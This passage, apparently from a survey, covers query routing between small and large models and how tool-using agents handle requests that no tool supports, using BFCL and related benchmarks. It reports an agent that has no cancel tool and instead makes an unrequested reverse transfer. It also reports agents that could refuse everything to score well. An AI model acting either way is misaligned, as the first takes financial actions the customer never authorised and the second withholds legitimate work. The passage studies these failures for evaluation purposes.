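average time = time for the small model + share routed × time for the large model

With the times above, routing 30% of queries to the large model gives an average response time of about 297 milliseconds, but users whose queries are routed still wait about a second. Rafe and Das estimated this effect for a small model that passed its uncertain queries to Gemma 4 31B. The median was 153 milliseconds, but the slowest 5% of queries took more than 1,039 milliseconds. Together, the two models matched Gemma's in-scope accuracy at 37% of its cost. However, the system could not reject queries, so it assigned an intent to every OOD query.

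The saving also depends on how common OOD queries are, because a good uncertainty score sends most of them to the language model. Suppose a system sends it 95% of OOD queries and 20% of in-scope ones. If 4% of messages are OOD, the language model handles 23% of the traffic. If 72% are OOD, as on Powerplay11, it handles 74%, so routing saves little.

### Agents that choose tools

A language model acting as an agent chooses among tools, such as functions that transfer money or look up a balance. For such an agent, an OOD query is a request that no tool can fulfil. This is close to Sali and Toraman's first design, except that an agent may have no "fallback" tool and can combine several tools or answer from its own knowledge.

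BFCL, a public benchmark for tool use, includes requests for which the agent should call no tool. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports results for several small models and training methods. The models correctly called no tool for 140 to 230 of 240 such requests, and for 544 to 773 of 884 in a second set. One training method improved these scores by making the model less willing to call any tool, which resembles lowering a detector's threshold. A model trained on examples of declining because a tool was missing declined 586 of the 884 requests, fewer than the 656 declined by a comparison model. The paper suggests that such training also needs examples that contrast a proper refusal with a mistaken call, much as hard negatives help an intent classifier.

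Benchmarks differ on what counts as a correct refusal. The scoring instructions for this part of BFCL in *UniACE* (2026) accept either a polite refusal or a direct answer from general knowledge, so a high score doesn't mean that the agent admits what it can't do. *AgentAbstain* (2026) is stricter. If the tools can't achieve the goal, the agent must say so, and a workaround counts as a failure. For example, a customer might ask a bank's agent to cancel a transfer when the agent has a tool for making transfers but none for cancelling them. The agent might try to move the same amount back from the recipient's account, which is a new transaction that the customer never asked for.

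An agent could score perfectly on unsupported requests by refusing everything. *RealControlBench* (2026) guards against this by adding the missing tool later in the conversation, after which the agent should call it. The benchmark also includes requests that a tool could fulfil if the user supplied a missing detail, such as the amount to transfer. The agent should ask for that detail, because the request is in scope and refusing it would be a false positive.
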